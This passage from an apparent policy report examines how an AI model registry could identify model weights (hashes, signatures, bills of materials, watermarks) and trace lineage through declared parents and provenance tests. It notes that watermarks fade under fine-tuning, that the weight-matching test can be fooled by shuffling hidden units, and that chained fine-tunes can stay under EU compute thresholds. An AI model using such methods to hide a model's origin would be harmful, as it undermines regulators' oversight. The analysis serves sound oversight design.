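A registry law could limit the power to suspend models by copying the court review in ARI's blueprint. ARI also proposes ending its whole scheme after nine years unless Congress renews it. An expiry date makes sense for the suspension power, but not for the registry entries.

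## Giving a set of weights an identifier

When the Chicago insurer's software looks up Heron in a registry, the name could refer to a product, a version of the model, the files that hold its weights, or a running service with its safeguards. Officials who suspend the entry need to know which of these the suspension covers.

### Two names for the same weights

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic also offers all its enterprise customers indirect use of Mythos 5.1 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for weaknesses.

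A registry of products would have three entries for this model, and a registry of weights would have one. If a tester found a way around Fable's safeguards, officials might want to suspend Fable and leave Mythos with its vetted users, which would require separate entries. If someone stole the weights, one entry would be better, because the thief would have the model behind all three products, without any safeguards that Anthropic runs separately from the weights.

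One name can also cover two sets of weights. When the previous version, Fable 5, came out in June, its safeguards sent questions on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates that this happened in less than 5% of sessions. An investigator with a harmful answer from "Fable 5" would therefore have to find out which model produced it.

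Some versions of a model have no product name. Anthropic, for example, saves snapshots of a model during training and has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The 2024 registry design would leave out such a version if it stayed in-house, even though a thief might prefer it to the finished product.

### What a hash identifies

A hash identifies a file by its contents, whatever anyone calls it. A widely used method, SHA-256, works like this:

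1. The software reads the file in blocks of 64 bytes.
2. It mixes each block into a running value of 256 bits, using fixed arithmetic.
3. After the last block, the running value is the hash, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits.

The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins 185f8db3. A file has the same hash on any computer, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Nobody can rebuild a model from its hash, so a company could give a registry the hash of its secret weights without revealing them.

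Large models usually come as many files. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that developers hash each file, list the hashes in a manifest, and compute one "root hash" for the whole model. A registry could store only the root hash and leave the manifest with the developer.

Suppose Heron has 70 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 140 GB. A quantised copy with 4 bits per parameter would take up 35 GB, ignoring some overhead. The two copies would usually behave much alike, but their hashes would be completely different. An official who searched a company's servers for the original's hash would miss the smaller copy, which is the one most people could afford to run.

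Registering the hash of the smaller copy as well would identify only that exact file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, quantised a small model to 4 bits twice, using the same source file and software release. They changed only a setting that determines whether the computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The difference in rounding occasionally made the software choose a different scale for a block of weights and so store different bytes. The two copies had different hashes but scored 10.750 and 10.744 on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

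Files with the same weights can have different hashes. For example, the quantising software that Liu and Tsai used can write a folder path from the maker's computer into the file. They avoided this problem by hashing only the weights. A registry should do the same and record that hash next to the one for the whole package. Otherwise, correcting a typing error in a settings file would make the package look like a new model.

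Liu and Tsai also examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantised models on Hugging Face. None recorded everything an outsider would need to rebuild the published file bit for bit and so confirm which weights it came from. In a smaller trial, they worked out the missing details for four collections and reproduced seven of the eight files exactly. A registry could probably fix much of this by requiring anyone who registers a quantised copy to record the software, settings and other inputs they used.

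### Signatures on model files

A hash shows whether two files match but not who made them. A developer can add this information with a digital signature. The developer keeps a private key, uses it to sign the list of hashes, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce the signature.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that one signature covers a model's weights, settings and other files. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

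The standard lets almost anyone sign a model's files. Signers can use a company certificate, a certificate they made themselves, or Sigstore, a service that can tie the signature to an online account. A self-made certificate shows only that somebody with a particular key signed the files. A registry would have to link each key to a verified company, as the EU's passport registry does with electronic seals.

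A valid signature proves that the key holder signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe or accurate. The signer can attach claims, such as a test score or a list of training data, but the Coalition for Secure AI treats each as true only "as attested by identity A". If a claim turns out to be false, the signature shows who made it, which would help a regulator impose a fine.

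A signature also doesn't prove that the signer trained the model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's own catalogue. Users check such copies against NVIDIA's certificate, which confirms that NVIDIA published them, but they have to trust NVIDIA that the model came from Meta. Quantised copies have the same problem. Heron's company may sign the 140 GB version, but a stranger often makes and signs the 35 GB one, and neither signature proves that the smaller version came from the larger.

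Some large companies have adopted signing. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, and Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models. When someone uploaded a model, the prototype automatically signed it under that person's account and recorded the signing in a public log. A registry could use the log to see who signed a file first.

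*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model collections on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. Those signatures covered edits to a collection, not a finished model, and the count predates the OpenSSF standard, so it is weak evidence of current use.

The computation involved shouldn't stop a registry from requiring signatures, because a developer would need to hash and sign a file only when registering it. At one gigabyte a second, hashing Heron's 140 GB would take under two and a half minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that checking very large models at every stage of their development is impractical with current methods, because each change requires new hashes and a new signature, but a registry wouldn't need checks at every stage.

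Signing a model's files doesn't help the Chicago insurer, which never receives them. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposed that providers also sign every answer, linking it to the model version and set-up that produced it. The proposal was one person's draft for an internet standard, and it expired on 2 October 2026. Heron's company could still sign a false statement about which model answered, but the insurer would then have evidence the company couldn't easily disown.

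### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials is a list of a product's parts. Software companies use a machine-readable version to look up which of their products contain a component when somebody finds a flaw in it. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the two most relevant formats: SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both are official standards and have begun to include fields for AI. A bill for Heron could list its version, licence, training data and base model.

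Anybody can issue an AI bill of materials for a model, including a stranger who runs a program on a public web page. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used such a program to generate bills for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, all with more than 100 downloads. On the program's own scale, the bills averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness. Every bill had all the required fields, but these include items such as the format version and serial number, which the program can fill in for any model. About 73% of the bills listed a licence, 39% named any datasets, and only 211 bills had a meaningful description of the model.

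A registry couldn't use the serial number as a model's identifier, because it identifies the bill, not the weights. Two people could each produce a bill for the same file, with different serial numbers.

A bill proves very little by itself, because whoever wrote it may have omitted a dataset or named the wrong base model. If it includes a hash of the weights and the developer signs it, a reader can at least tell which model it describes and who is responsible for it. Erfan and colleagues mention a tool, AIBoMGen, that writes and signs the bill during training. This leaves less opportunity to alter the record afterwards, though a registry would still have to trust the computer that ran the tool.

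### Marks inside the weights

Hashes and signatures no longer identify a model once somebody alters the file. Developers can instead build a watermark into the weights before publishing them, so that the model's text contains a hidden pattern. An official could then look for the pattern in a service's answers without seeing any files.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) puts the mark in the model's last layer, which scores every possible next word or piece of a word. A secret key determines several lists of favoured words, and the context determines which list applies. The altered layer gives words on that list slightly higher scores. No single word choice looks odd, but over a long text the favoured words appear more often than they would without the mark. To check a text, the developer compares how likely it is under the marked and the original weights.

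The developer has to keep the original last layer secret, so this method doesn't work on a model whose unmarked weights are already public. Outsiders also can't run the check. A registry would have to rely on the developer's checking service or hold the secret itself, and holding the secret would give thieves another reason to break into the registry.

Existing marks often weaken when people modify the model in ordinary ways. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested the methods available at the time and found that they weren't durable. More recent measurements come from *MarkTune* (2025), *OpenMarkX* (2025) and *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026). The false alarm rate in the table is the share of unmarked texts that the test wrongly flags.

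| Later change to the model | Marked texts detected | False alarm rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 1% | *MarkTune* |
| Weights stored at 8 bits | 75% | 1% | *MarkTune* |
| Merging | 58% | 1% | *MarkTune* |
| None | about 98% | 1% | Scharff and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning, tested on the new training subject | 15–25% | 1% | Scharff and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning, tested on other subjects | 28–40% | 1% | Scharff and colleagues |
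| 300 steps of fine-tuning | 70% | 5% | *OpenMarkX* |
| 1,500 steps of fine-tuning | 37% | 5% | *OpenMarkX* |

The experiments used different models and texts, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods. Marks are improving, though. The best earlier methods that *OpenMarkX* tested detected only 23% of texts after 1,500 steps. Scharff and colleagues simulated merges while training a mark, which raised detection after one type of merge by an average of 25 percentage points.

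A detection rate of 20% is poor for tracing a single text but may be good enough for recognising a model. An investigator who suspected that a service ran on Heron could collect 100 answers. The test would flag about 20 of them if she was right and about one if the service used an unmarked model. This assumes that the 1% false alarm rate also holds for the other model's writing. It might not with Bakshi and colleagues' method, because the scores of unmarked text vary with its source.

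A mark that survives fine-tuning can't distinguish Heron from its descendants. A missing mark proves nothing, because the model may never have had one, later training may have erased it, or somebody may have removed it. Marks are therefore better as evidence in an investigation than as registry numbers. The same is true of fingerprints, which are traits that models acquire without anyone planting them and that can show which models are related.

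### An identifier with four levels

Product registries solve a similar problem by numbering things at several levels, as the EU does with models, batches and items. A model registry could use four. Suppose the registry gives Heron's company the number 0417:

- **Family:** 0417-HERON covers every version that the company develops under the name.
- **Version:** 0417-HERON-2 is one finished set of weights, however the company stores it.
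- **File:** 0417-HERON-2-F1 is the 140 GB package and 0417-HERON-2-F2 is the company's own 35 GB copy. Each entry contains the hashes and the company's signature, and the second also records how the company made the copy.
- **Deployment:** 0417-D19 is a working service. Its entry names the versions and files it uses, any adapters, the safeguards, and who may have access.

The deployment number doesn't contain a version number because one service can use several versions. Fable 5, for example, would be one deployment linked to two versions. Several deployments can also share a version, as Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Security would. The hash belongs in the file's entry rather than its number, so that people can read the number aloud and the registry can add a second type of hash later.

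The registry could use the file's entry to list the organisations that the company has given copies to, instead of numbering identical copies. This would be feasible for a closed model but not for published weights.

Different legal duties would need different levels. Some of these duties already exist, and others are only proposals:

| Duty | Level it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the EU that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP | Version, with a provisional number during training | The final files may not exist yet |
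| Publish California's transparency report | Version | The duty applies to each new or substantially modified model |
| Register a hiring tool in the EU, or a chatbot in China | Deployment, linked to a version | Officials could then find every product that runs on a faulty model |
| Check a model before buying access | Deployment | The buyer deals with a service and never sees the files |
| Suspend a model | Version for a dangerous ability, deployment for a failed safeguard | Suspending the version would stop every service that uses it |
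| Report stolen weights | File and version | Investigators need the hash to recognise exact copies |
| Keep an archive | File | Someone has to store a particular set of bytes |
| Delete a model | Version, including every file under it | Otherwise the company could delete F1 and keep F2 |

None of these duties requires the family level, although it would help officials find related versions if, for example, the company discovered a problem in their shared training data. New York's current register lists companies, so it wouldn't need any of the four levels.

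Deployments would create the most paperwork. A company may adjust its filters every week, and issuing a new number each time would make the registry useless to buyers. It would be better to add a dated note to the existing entry, and to issue a new number only when the company changes the version or who may use the service. Investigators could then find out which weights and safeguards produced a past harmful answer, which is apparently not possible with China's filing numbers.

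## Recording and testing which model came from which

A registry entry can identify Heron's weights exactly without showing which other models were derived from them. To show that, the registry must also record each model's parents. Officials need a way to check this record, because the maker of a derivative may omit a parent or name the wrong one.

### Lineage as a graph

A directed graph is a convenient way to record lineage. Each model is a point, and each derivation is an arrow from parent to child. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single graph of this kind covering all public models. Each point stands for a model at one moment in its training, so further training adds a new point and leaves the old one unchanged. As a result, no model can be its own ancestor.

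Suppose an outside developer makes a second fine-tune of Heron, called Bittern. Somebody merges Bittern with Egret, the first fine-tune, to make Stork. Another company then trains a new model, Kestrel, on Stork's answers.

| Model | How its maker produced it | Direct parents |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | Training from scratch | None |
| Egret | Fine-tuning | Heron |
| Bittern | Fine-tuning | Heron |
| Stork | Merging | Egret and Bittern |
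| Kestrel | Distillation | Stork, through its answers only |

The registry only needs to store the five arrows between parents and children. If a tester finds that Heron helps people break into networks, an official can follow the arrows forward to all four descendants. If the problem began with the data that Bittern's maker used, the same search from Bittern finds only Stork and Kestrel. The search produces a list of models to test, but it doesn't prove that they are dangerous, since later training may have removed the ability.

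The damage from a missing arrow depends on where it is. If Egret's maker doesn't name Heron as a parent, a search from Heron misses Egret but still reaches Stork through Bittern. If Stork's maker names only Egret, a search from Bittern finds nothing. The maker of a merged model therefore has to list every parent.

### What developers declare on Hugging Face

The nearest thing to a public lineage graph comes from Hugging Face. A model card can begin with a block of structured data whose `base_model` field names the parent model. The site's tags repeat the name and usually give the type of derivation, so anyone can download the tags and draw the graph. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool for testing lineage, points out that the field is optional and that nobody verifies it. The field also holds a name rather than a hash, so if a developer replaces the files under that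 name, the link no longer shows which weights the child came from.

In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected the records of all 2,556,240 models on the site in February 2026. They looked for each model's parent first in the tags and then in several other fields, including the settings file that comes with an adapter. They found a usable parent for 750,495 models, or about 29%. Horwitz and colleagues had reported just under 30% when the site had about 1.5 million models, so the record doesn't seem to have become more complete as the site grew.

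Some of the other 71% have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, but nobody knows how many. A blank field can mean that the model has no parent, that its parent is unknown, or that the developer didn't bother to fill it in. A registry could remove much of this confusion by requiring developers who don't name a parent to choose "no parent" or "unknown parent".

Wei and colleagues' graph contains 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantised copies and 14,455 merges. Adapters may be the largest group partly because an adapter can't be used without its base model, which gives developers a practical reason to name the base in the adapter's settings file. They don't need to name the base for a fine-tune to run.

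Laufer and colleagues found lines of descent nearly 40 generations long in some model families, though they counted only the links that developers had declared. They treated models of different sizes from the same company as separate families, because each size usually has its own base model.

Other families are too large for the term to be useful. Wei and colleagues found 29,362 groups of connected models, the largest of which contained 299,490 models, or 43.7% of the graph. That group includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, which different companies trained separately. Models with several parents join such families. NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B, for example, appears in the graph as a merge of an image model from Google and a language model from Alibaba. Suspending every model connected to Heron could therefore affect hundreds of thousands that have none of its weights.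 An official could avoid this by following the arrows forward from Heron and suspending only the models they lead to.

### Filling in missing parents

Model cards often mention a parent model in their text even when the structured field is empty. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a very simple program that listed the model names in a card in order of appearance, without seeing the structured data. The list included the correct parent for 54.3% of 2,055 known parent-child links, and in nearly all of those cases the parent was the first name. The program would probably do worse on models with no declared parent, because their makers may also have written less in the card.

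For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, trained annotators earning $25 an hour recorded the parents and other details of 2,875 popular models, because the site's own data often lacked them. Regular reviews aimed to keep the annotators' accuracy above 90%. Those models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, so a small team at a registry could check the parents of the most widely used models. The team would still miss an obscure fine-tune downloaded by a handful of criminals, which might matter more to the registry's work.

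The same study found that three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, often by quantising them, received over 22% of recent downloads. A registry could get many accurate links by requiring such groups to name the exact version they started from. There are few of these groups, they know which version they used, and they probably want to keep their accounts on the site.

### Licence terms that disappear between generations

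Licences give some idea of whether conditions meant to pass from a parent model to its child actually do. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 declared links and found that the child's differed from the parent's in 15% of them, mostly changing from restrictive to permissive. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the licence, and it forbids some uses. When a Gemma model's child had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions on use.

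Not every change breaks the parent's terms, but the direction of the changes suggests that developers care more about making their models easy to use than about legal risk. More terms disappear when people build models into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects, and found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application dropped restrictive clauses. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises anyone who wants to use a model to check the upstream licences, because the model's own label is unreliable.

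Safety warnings could disappear in the same way. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives' cards contain wording such as "automatically generated". If Heron's entry warned that the model could help with hacking, a registry should follow the arrow between the two models to display that warning on Egret's entry, rather than rely on Egret's maker to copy it.

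### A test on weights

Declarations don't help when a developer wants to hide a parent model. If officials can get the weights of both models, they can test whether the two share an origin.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on how training begins. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which are small steps in the calculation, and the developer first gives them random weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections wouldn't change the model's answers. Training changes the weights but leaves each unit in its place, so unit 1 of a fine-tune still looks more like unit 1 of its parent than like any of the parent's other units.

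The test works in four steps:

1. Software compares every unit in a layer of one model with every unit in the same layer of the other.
2. It pairs the units off so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
3. It measures how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.
4. It converts each layer's correlation into a p-value and combines the p-values across layers.

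A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights.

Suppose a layer had only five units. For Heron and Egret, the software would probably pair 1 with 1, 2 with 2 and so on, for a correlation of 1. For an unrelated model, it might pair units 1 to 5 with units 4, 1, 5, 3 and 2, for a correlation of −0.2. Five unrelated units would line up perfectly by chance once in 120 tries, but with thousands of units this would practically never happen.

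Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as much data as Meta had used for Llama 2.

Someone can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version that uses two sets of weights feeding the same hidden units. They conjecture that anyone who shuffles one set has to shuffle the other in the same way, or the model's answers will change. The software pairs the two models' hidden units twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. This also works on models with different architectures. For example, it identified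 which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were used by Meta to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

The second version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as real p-values would be. Zhu and colleagues also tried to fool the test by replacing part of one layer in a fine-tuned model with a newly trained substitute. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and the test linked the fine-tuned model to its parent every time.

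In another check, they trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four points. The second version gave values between 0.027 and 0.809. An official using the usual cut-off of 0.05 would have wrongly linked the two models at the last of those points. Related models scored so much lower that a registry could set a far stricter cut-off and probably miss few of them.

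A positive result shows only that two models share an origin. Egret and Bittern would test positive against each other, although neither is the other's parent. Officials would need release dates, training records or further analysis to decide which model, if either, came from the other.

### A test on outputs

Officials who can reach a model only through an interface need a different test. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduces one that requires only sending prompts and reading answers.

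The tester sends the same short, random prompts to both models and counts how often they produce the same next token. The prompts shouldn't have an obvious continuation like "To be or not to", which nearly any model would continue with "be". The share of matching tokens measures how similar the models are.

That share means little by itself, because unrelated models also agree some of the time. The tester therefore compares the suspect with several control models that are similar in purpose but aren't its ancestors. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with its supposed parent no more often than with the control. The tester calculates a p-value for each comparison, using a stricter cut-off to allow for the number of comparisons, and declares a match only if the suspect agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than with every control.

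Suppose a service gives the same next token as Heron on 450 of 1,000 prompts, and the closest control matches it on 300. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance, so the test would identify Heron as the parent. If the closest control matched on 440, the gap could easily be due to chance, and the test would identify no parent.

Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on two collections with more than 600 models in total. Between 90% and 95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it found between 80% and 90% of the true links. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for much larger frontier models. The share of correct matches also depends on how many of the tested models are derivatives. In the larger collection, 383 of the 531 models were. If an official tested hundreds of services and only two of them ran on Heron, a larger share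 of the matches would be false.

False matches can also happen when two developers train models on much the same material, such as medical textbooks, or when the controls are a poor comparison. The test can miss a real derivative if its maker changed it heavily. Nikolić and colleagues didn't address opponents who know about the test and alter their models' answers to avoid it.

Some people will probably try to defeat fingerprinting. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of fingerprinting methods, covers techniques for both finding and removing fingerprints. Bin Adil and Aamir note that attacks have already beaten fingerprints that researchers thought were robust. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence, so that a cheat has to defeat all of them.

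### Working out what went into a merge

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples a model's weights at fixed positions. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, which takes around two minutes on an ordinary connection. It can also match a quantised copy to its original, which a hash cannot do. A 4-bit copy of a Mistral model had a similarity score of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

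The samples can also show the proportions in which models were merged. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents, so each sampled weight in the child should combine the parents' corresponding weights in about the same proportions. If a weight is 2.0 in Egret, 3.0 in Bittern and 2.4 in Stork, Stork could be a mixture of 60% Egret and 40% Bittern. A single weight is not enough evidence, so the tool looks for proportions that fit about half a million of them. In a trial on a merge with published proportions, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true values.

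This works only if the tool already has samples from the parents. A close relative of one parent can also look like a merge, because adding a second candidate always improves the fit a little. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore call a model a merge only when the second candidate clearly improves the fit, and accept that they will miss some real merges.

### Searching a large registry

A test that works well on one suspected pair can produce mostly false leads when officials use it to search a large list. Suppose a test wrongly links unrelated models 0.1% of the time and always finds the true parent. An official has an unlabelled model with one parent somewhere in the registry, and compares it with every entry:

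| Registered models | False matches, on average | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | About 83% |
| 20,000 | 20 | About 5% |
| 2 million | 2,000 | About 0.05% |

With 200 frontier models, the official would usually get one name, and it would usually be right. With 2 million models, roughly the number on Hugging Face, she would get the right name along with about 2,000 wrong ones. Checking all 2 million public models against each of 200 registered ones would take 400 million comparisons and produce about 400,000 false matches.

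A stricter cut-off, with an error rate of one in 10 million, would bring the average number of false matches for 2 million models back down to 0.2. Zhu and colleagues' related pairs scored low enough to pass such a cut-off easily. But it's hard to confirm that an error rate is that low. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool made no false matches in 107 comparisons with the wrong base model, but a tool with a true error rate of nearly 3% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing equally well. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 comparisons without a mistake.

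Nikolić and colleagues avoid thousands of false matches by picking the most similar candidate first and testing only whether it stands out from the rest. The official would get one name at most, though that name could be wrong if the true parent isn't registered. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that instead returns a shortlist, designed to include all the true relatives with a probability the user sets in advance. A shortlist suits an investigator who plans to examine each model, but it would be a poor basis for suspending every model on it.

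Computing wouldn't be a serious obstacle, since 100 computers could sample 2 million models in about a month at two minutes per model. Officials could use those samples to identify suspects, then run the slower tests only on the closest matches. Checking the matches would probably take most of their time.

### Models trained on another model's answers

Tests on weights can't show that Kestrel was distilled from Stork, because Kestrel has none of Stork's weights. Zhu and colleagues define a distilled model as independent of the model it was distilled from, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no test on weights can detect distillation.

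A test on outputs might detect the link, because Kestrel learned to imitate Stork. But Nikolić and colleagues designed their test for fine-tuning and similar changes, and its results for those don't show how well it would detect distillation. A positive result would also be hard to interpret, because Kestrel might resemble Stork after learning from its answers or because both models learned from the same public data. If Stork's maker served the model only through an interface, the maker's logs might be better evidence, since they could show an account collecting millions of answers. There would be no such logs for a model with published weights.

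The remaining evidence is mostly what developers choose to reveal. *Don't Trust the Label* cites a finding that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have their training datasets listed in the structured data, so even if Stork's answers were published as a dataset, there would usually be no recorded link to the models trained on it.

When developers publish the details, a model's known ancestry can be very large. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced the models and data behind several recent releases, including models that generated or judged training examples. Olmo 3 Instruct, which is unusually well documented, had 409 upstream items, some eight steps away. DR Tulu had only 17, partly because its public record is thinner. A registry that only counted ancestors would therefore make the most open developers look the most dependent on others.

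A registry should therefore record distillation as a separate kind of arrow. Officials can then ignore these arrows when they look for copies of Heron's weights and include them when they trace where a dangerous ability may have spread, though many of them are probably missing.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group measured the spread of the weights in one part of each layer and compared how it changed from the first layer to the last in each model. The correlation between the two models was 0.927. The group reported that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7, and related ones above 0.9.

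Huawei denied the claim. The group's analysis disappeared from the site where it had been published, and the argument continued in the press, but no neutral party could repeat the analysis. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the dispute was never settled. The correlation was a good reason to investigate, but it summarises each layer in a single number, and two companies could conceivably arrive at similar curves without sharing any weights. Comparing the models unit by unit would provide stronger evidence.

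Zhu and colleagues got a much clearer result for Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral AI. Their test linked it to Meta's Llama 2 70B with a p-value too small for the computer to represent. The same test found no sign of shared weights between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, even though Meta made both and named both Llama.

A registry authority could run such a test itself in a dispute like the one over Pangu. It could also ask the company for snapshots from early in training, which should show the weights developing from a random start. If the company had filed hashes of those snapshots during training, it would be harder to fabricate them after the accusation. Until the authority finished, the registry should mark the claimed link between the models as disputed and show the company's denial beside it. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a lineage tool can make,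 and one would do more harm in an official register than in an anonymous post.

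## When a modified model needs its own entry

A complete record of lineage would need an entry for every derivative. Developers have declared more than 240,000 fine-tunes on Hugging Face alone, and an official who spent ten minutes on each would need about 24 years of full-time work. But if only base models had entries, the registry would include Heron but omit Egret, which may be more dangerous.

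A registry law has to define how much a model can change before somebody must register it again. The most detailed rules so far rely mainly on measures of scale, such as training compute.

### The EU's one-third rule

Under the AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model has to document it. The Act recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but it doesn't define when the person who did the fine-tuning becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose that an outside developer becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

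Suppose Heron took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, less than in the earlier example. The threshold is then 10^25 FLOP. A firm in Lisbon that fine-tunes Heron with 10^24 FLOP uses one thirtieth of the original compute, so it doesn't become a provider.

The Commission chose a proportion because training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. Its draft had used a fixed threshold of around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's note *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The Lisbon firm would have exceeded that threshold more than 300 times over. The final rule exempts almost everyone who modifies a model, as the Commission intended. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

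An outside developer often doesn't know how much compute the original model took. If it can't find out or estimate the figure, it uses a fallback threshold: a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. A firm that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify Heron would be below the threshold based on Heron's actual compute but above the fallback of about 3.3 × 10^24. It would become a provider only because Heron's company had kept its compute figure secret.

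The real line isn't exact either, because the European Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30%. If Heron's company reports 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be between 2.1 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25, so the line could be between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A developer who crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, including the new training data. If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The developer must then notify the Commission, as Heron's company did, and assess and reduce the risks.

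The one-third rule doesn't apply to Heron's own company. The Commission considers a model to begin with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and it counts anything the same company does to it afterwards as part of the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, reads the guidelines the same way. If the company used a further 2 × 10^25 FLOP on Heron, twice the amount that would make an outsider a provider, it would still have one model. It would have to update its documentation and keep assessing the risks, but a registry that copied this rule could have a single entry for versions with very different abilities.

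The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Ten fine-tunes by ten firms

Suppose ten firms fine-tune Heron in turn, each starting from the previous firm's model and using 10^24 FLOP. Together they use 10^25 FLOP, which is exactly a third of Heron's original compute. The rule requires more than a third, so even if somebody added up all the steps, the total would not exceed the threshold until an eleventh firm fine-tuned the model.

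Nobody has to add up successive changes by different firms, because the guidelines have no rule for them. The guidelines also leave it unclear whether the eleventh firm should compare its work with Heron or with the model it received. By then, training that model has taken a total of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the firm's compute would be only one fortieth of that. Firms could continue the chain for as long as they wanted without any of them becoming a provider.

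A single firm that split a large modification into ten parts would probably find it harder to avoid a separate entry, because the Commission could treat the parts as one modification. The guidelines don't settle this either.

The rule also treats similar amounts of work very differently. A developer that trains a language model from scratch with 10^24 FLOP would normally be a provider, because the Commission's usual threshold for a general-purpose model is 10^23. The Lisbon firm uses the same amount of compute to modify a model that is already much more capable, but has no obligations under the rule.

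Merged models are harder to classify because averaging two sets of weights takes very little compute. When the European Commission calculates a merged model's total compute, it includes the compute used to train the models that were combined. It isn't clear whether the one-third rule counts merges in the same way. If it does, the maker of Stork becomes a provider immediately, because the compute behind both of Stork's parents includes Heron's training. Otherwise, no merge will ever reach the threshold by itself.

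Developers who distill a model don't have to count the compute that trained the parent. Kestrel's maker would count Kestrel's own training and the compute used to generate Stork's answers, including any it threw away. It could leave out the compute used for the answers if they were publicly accessible.

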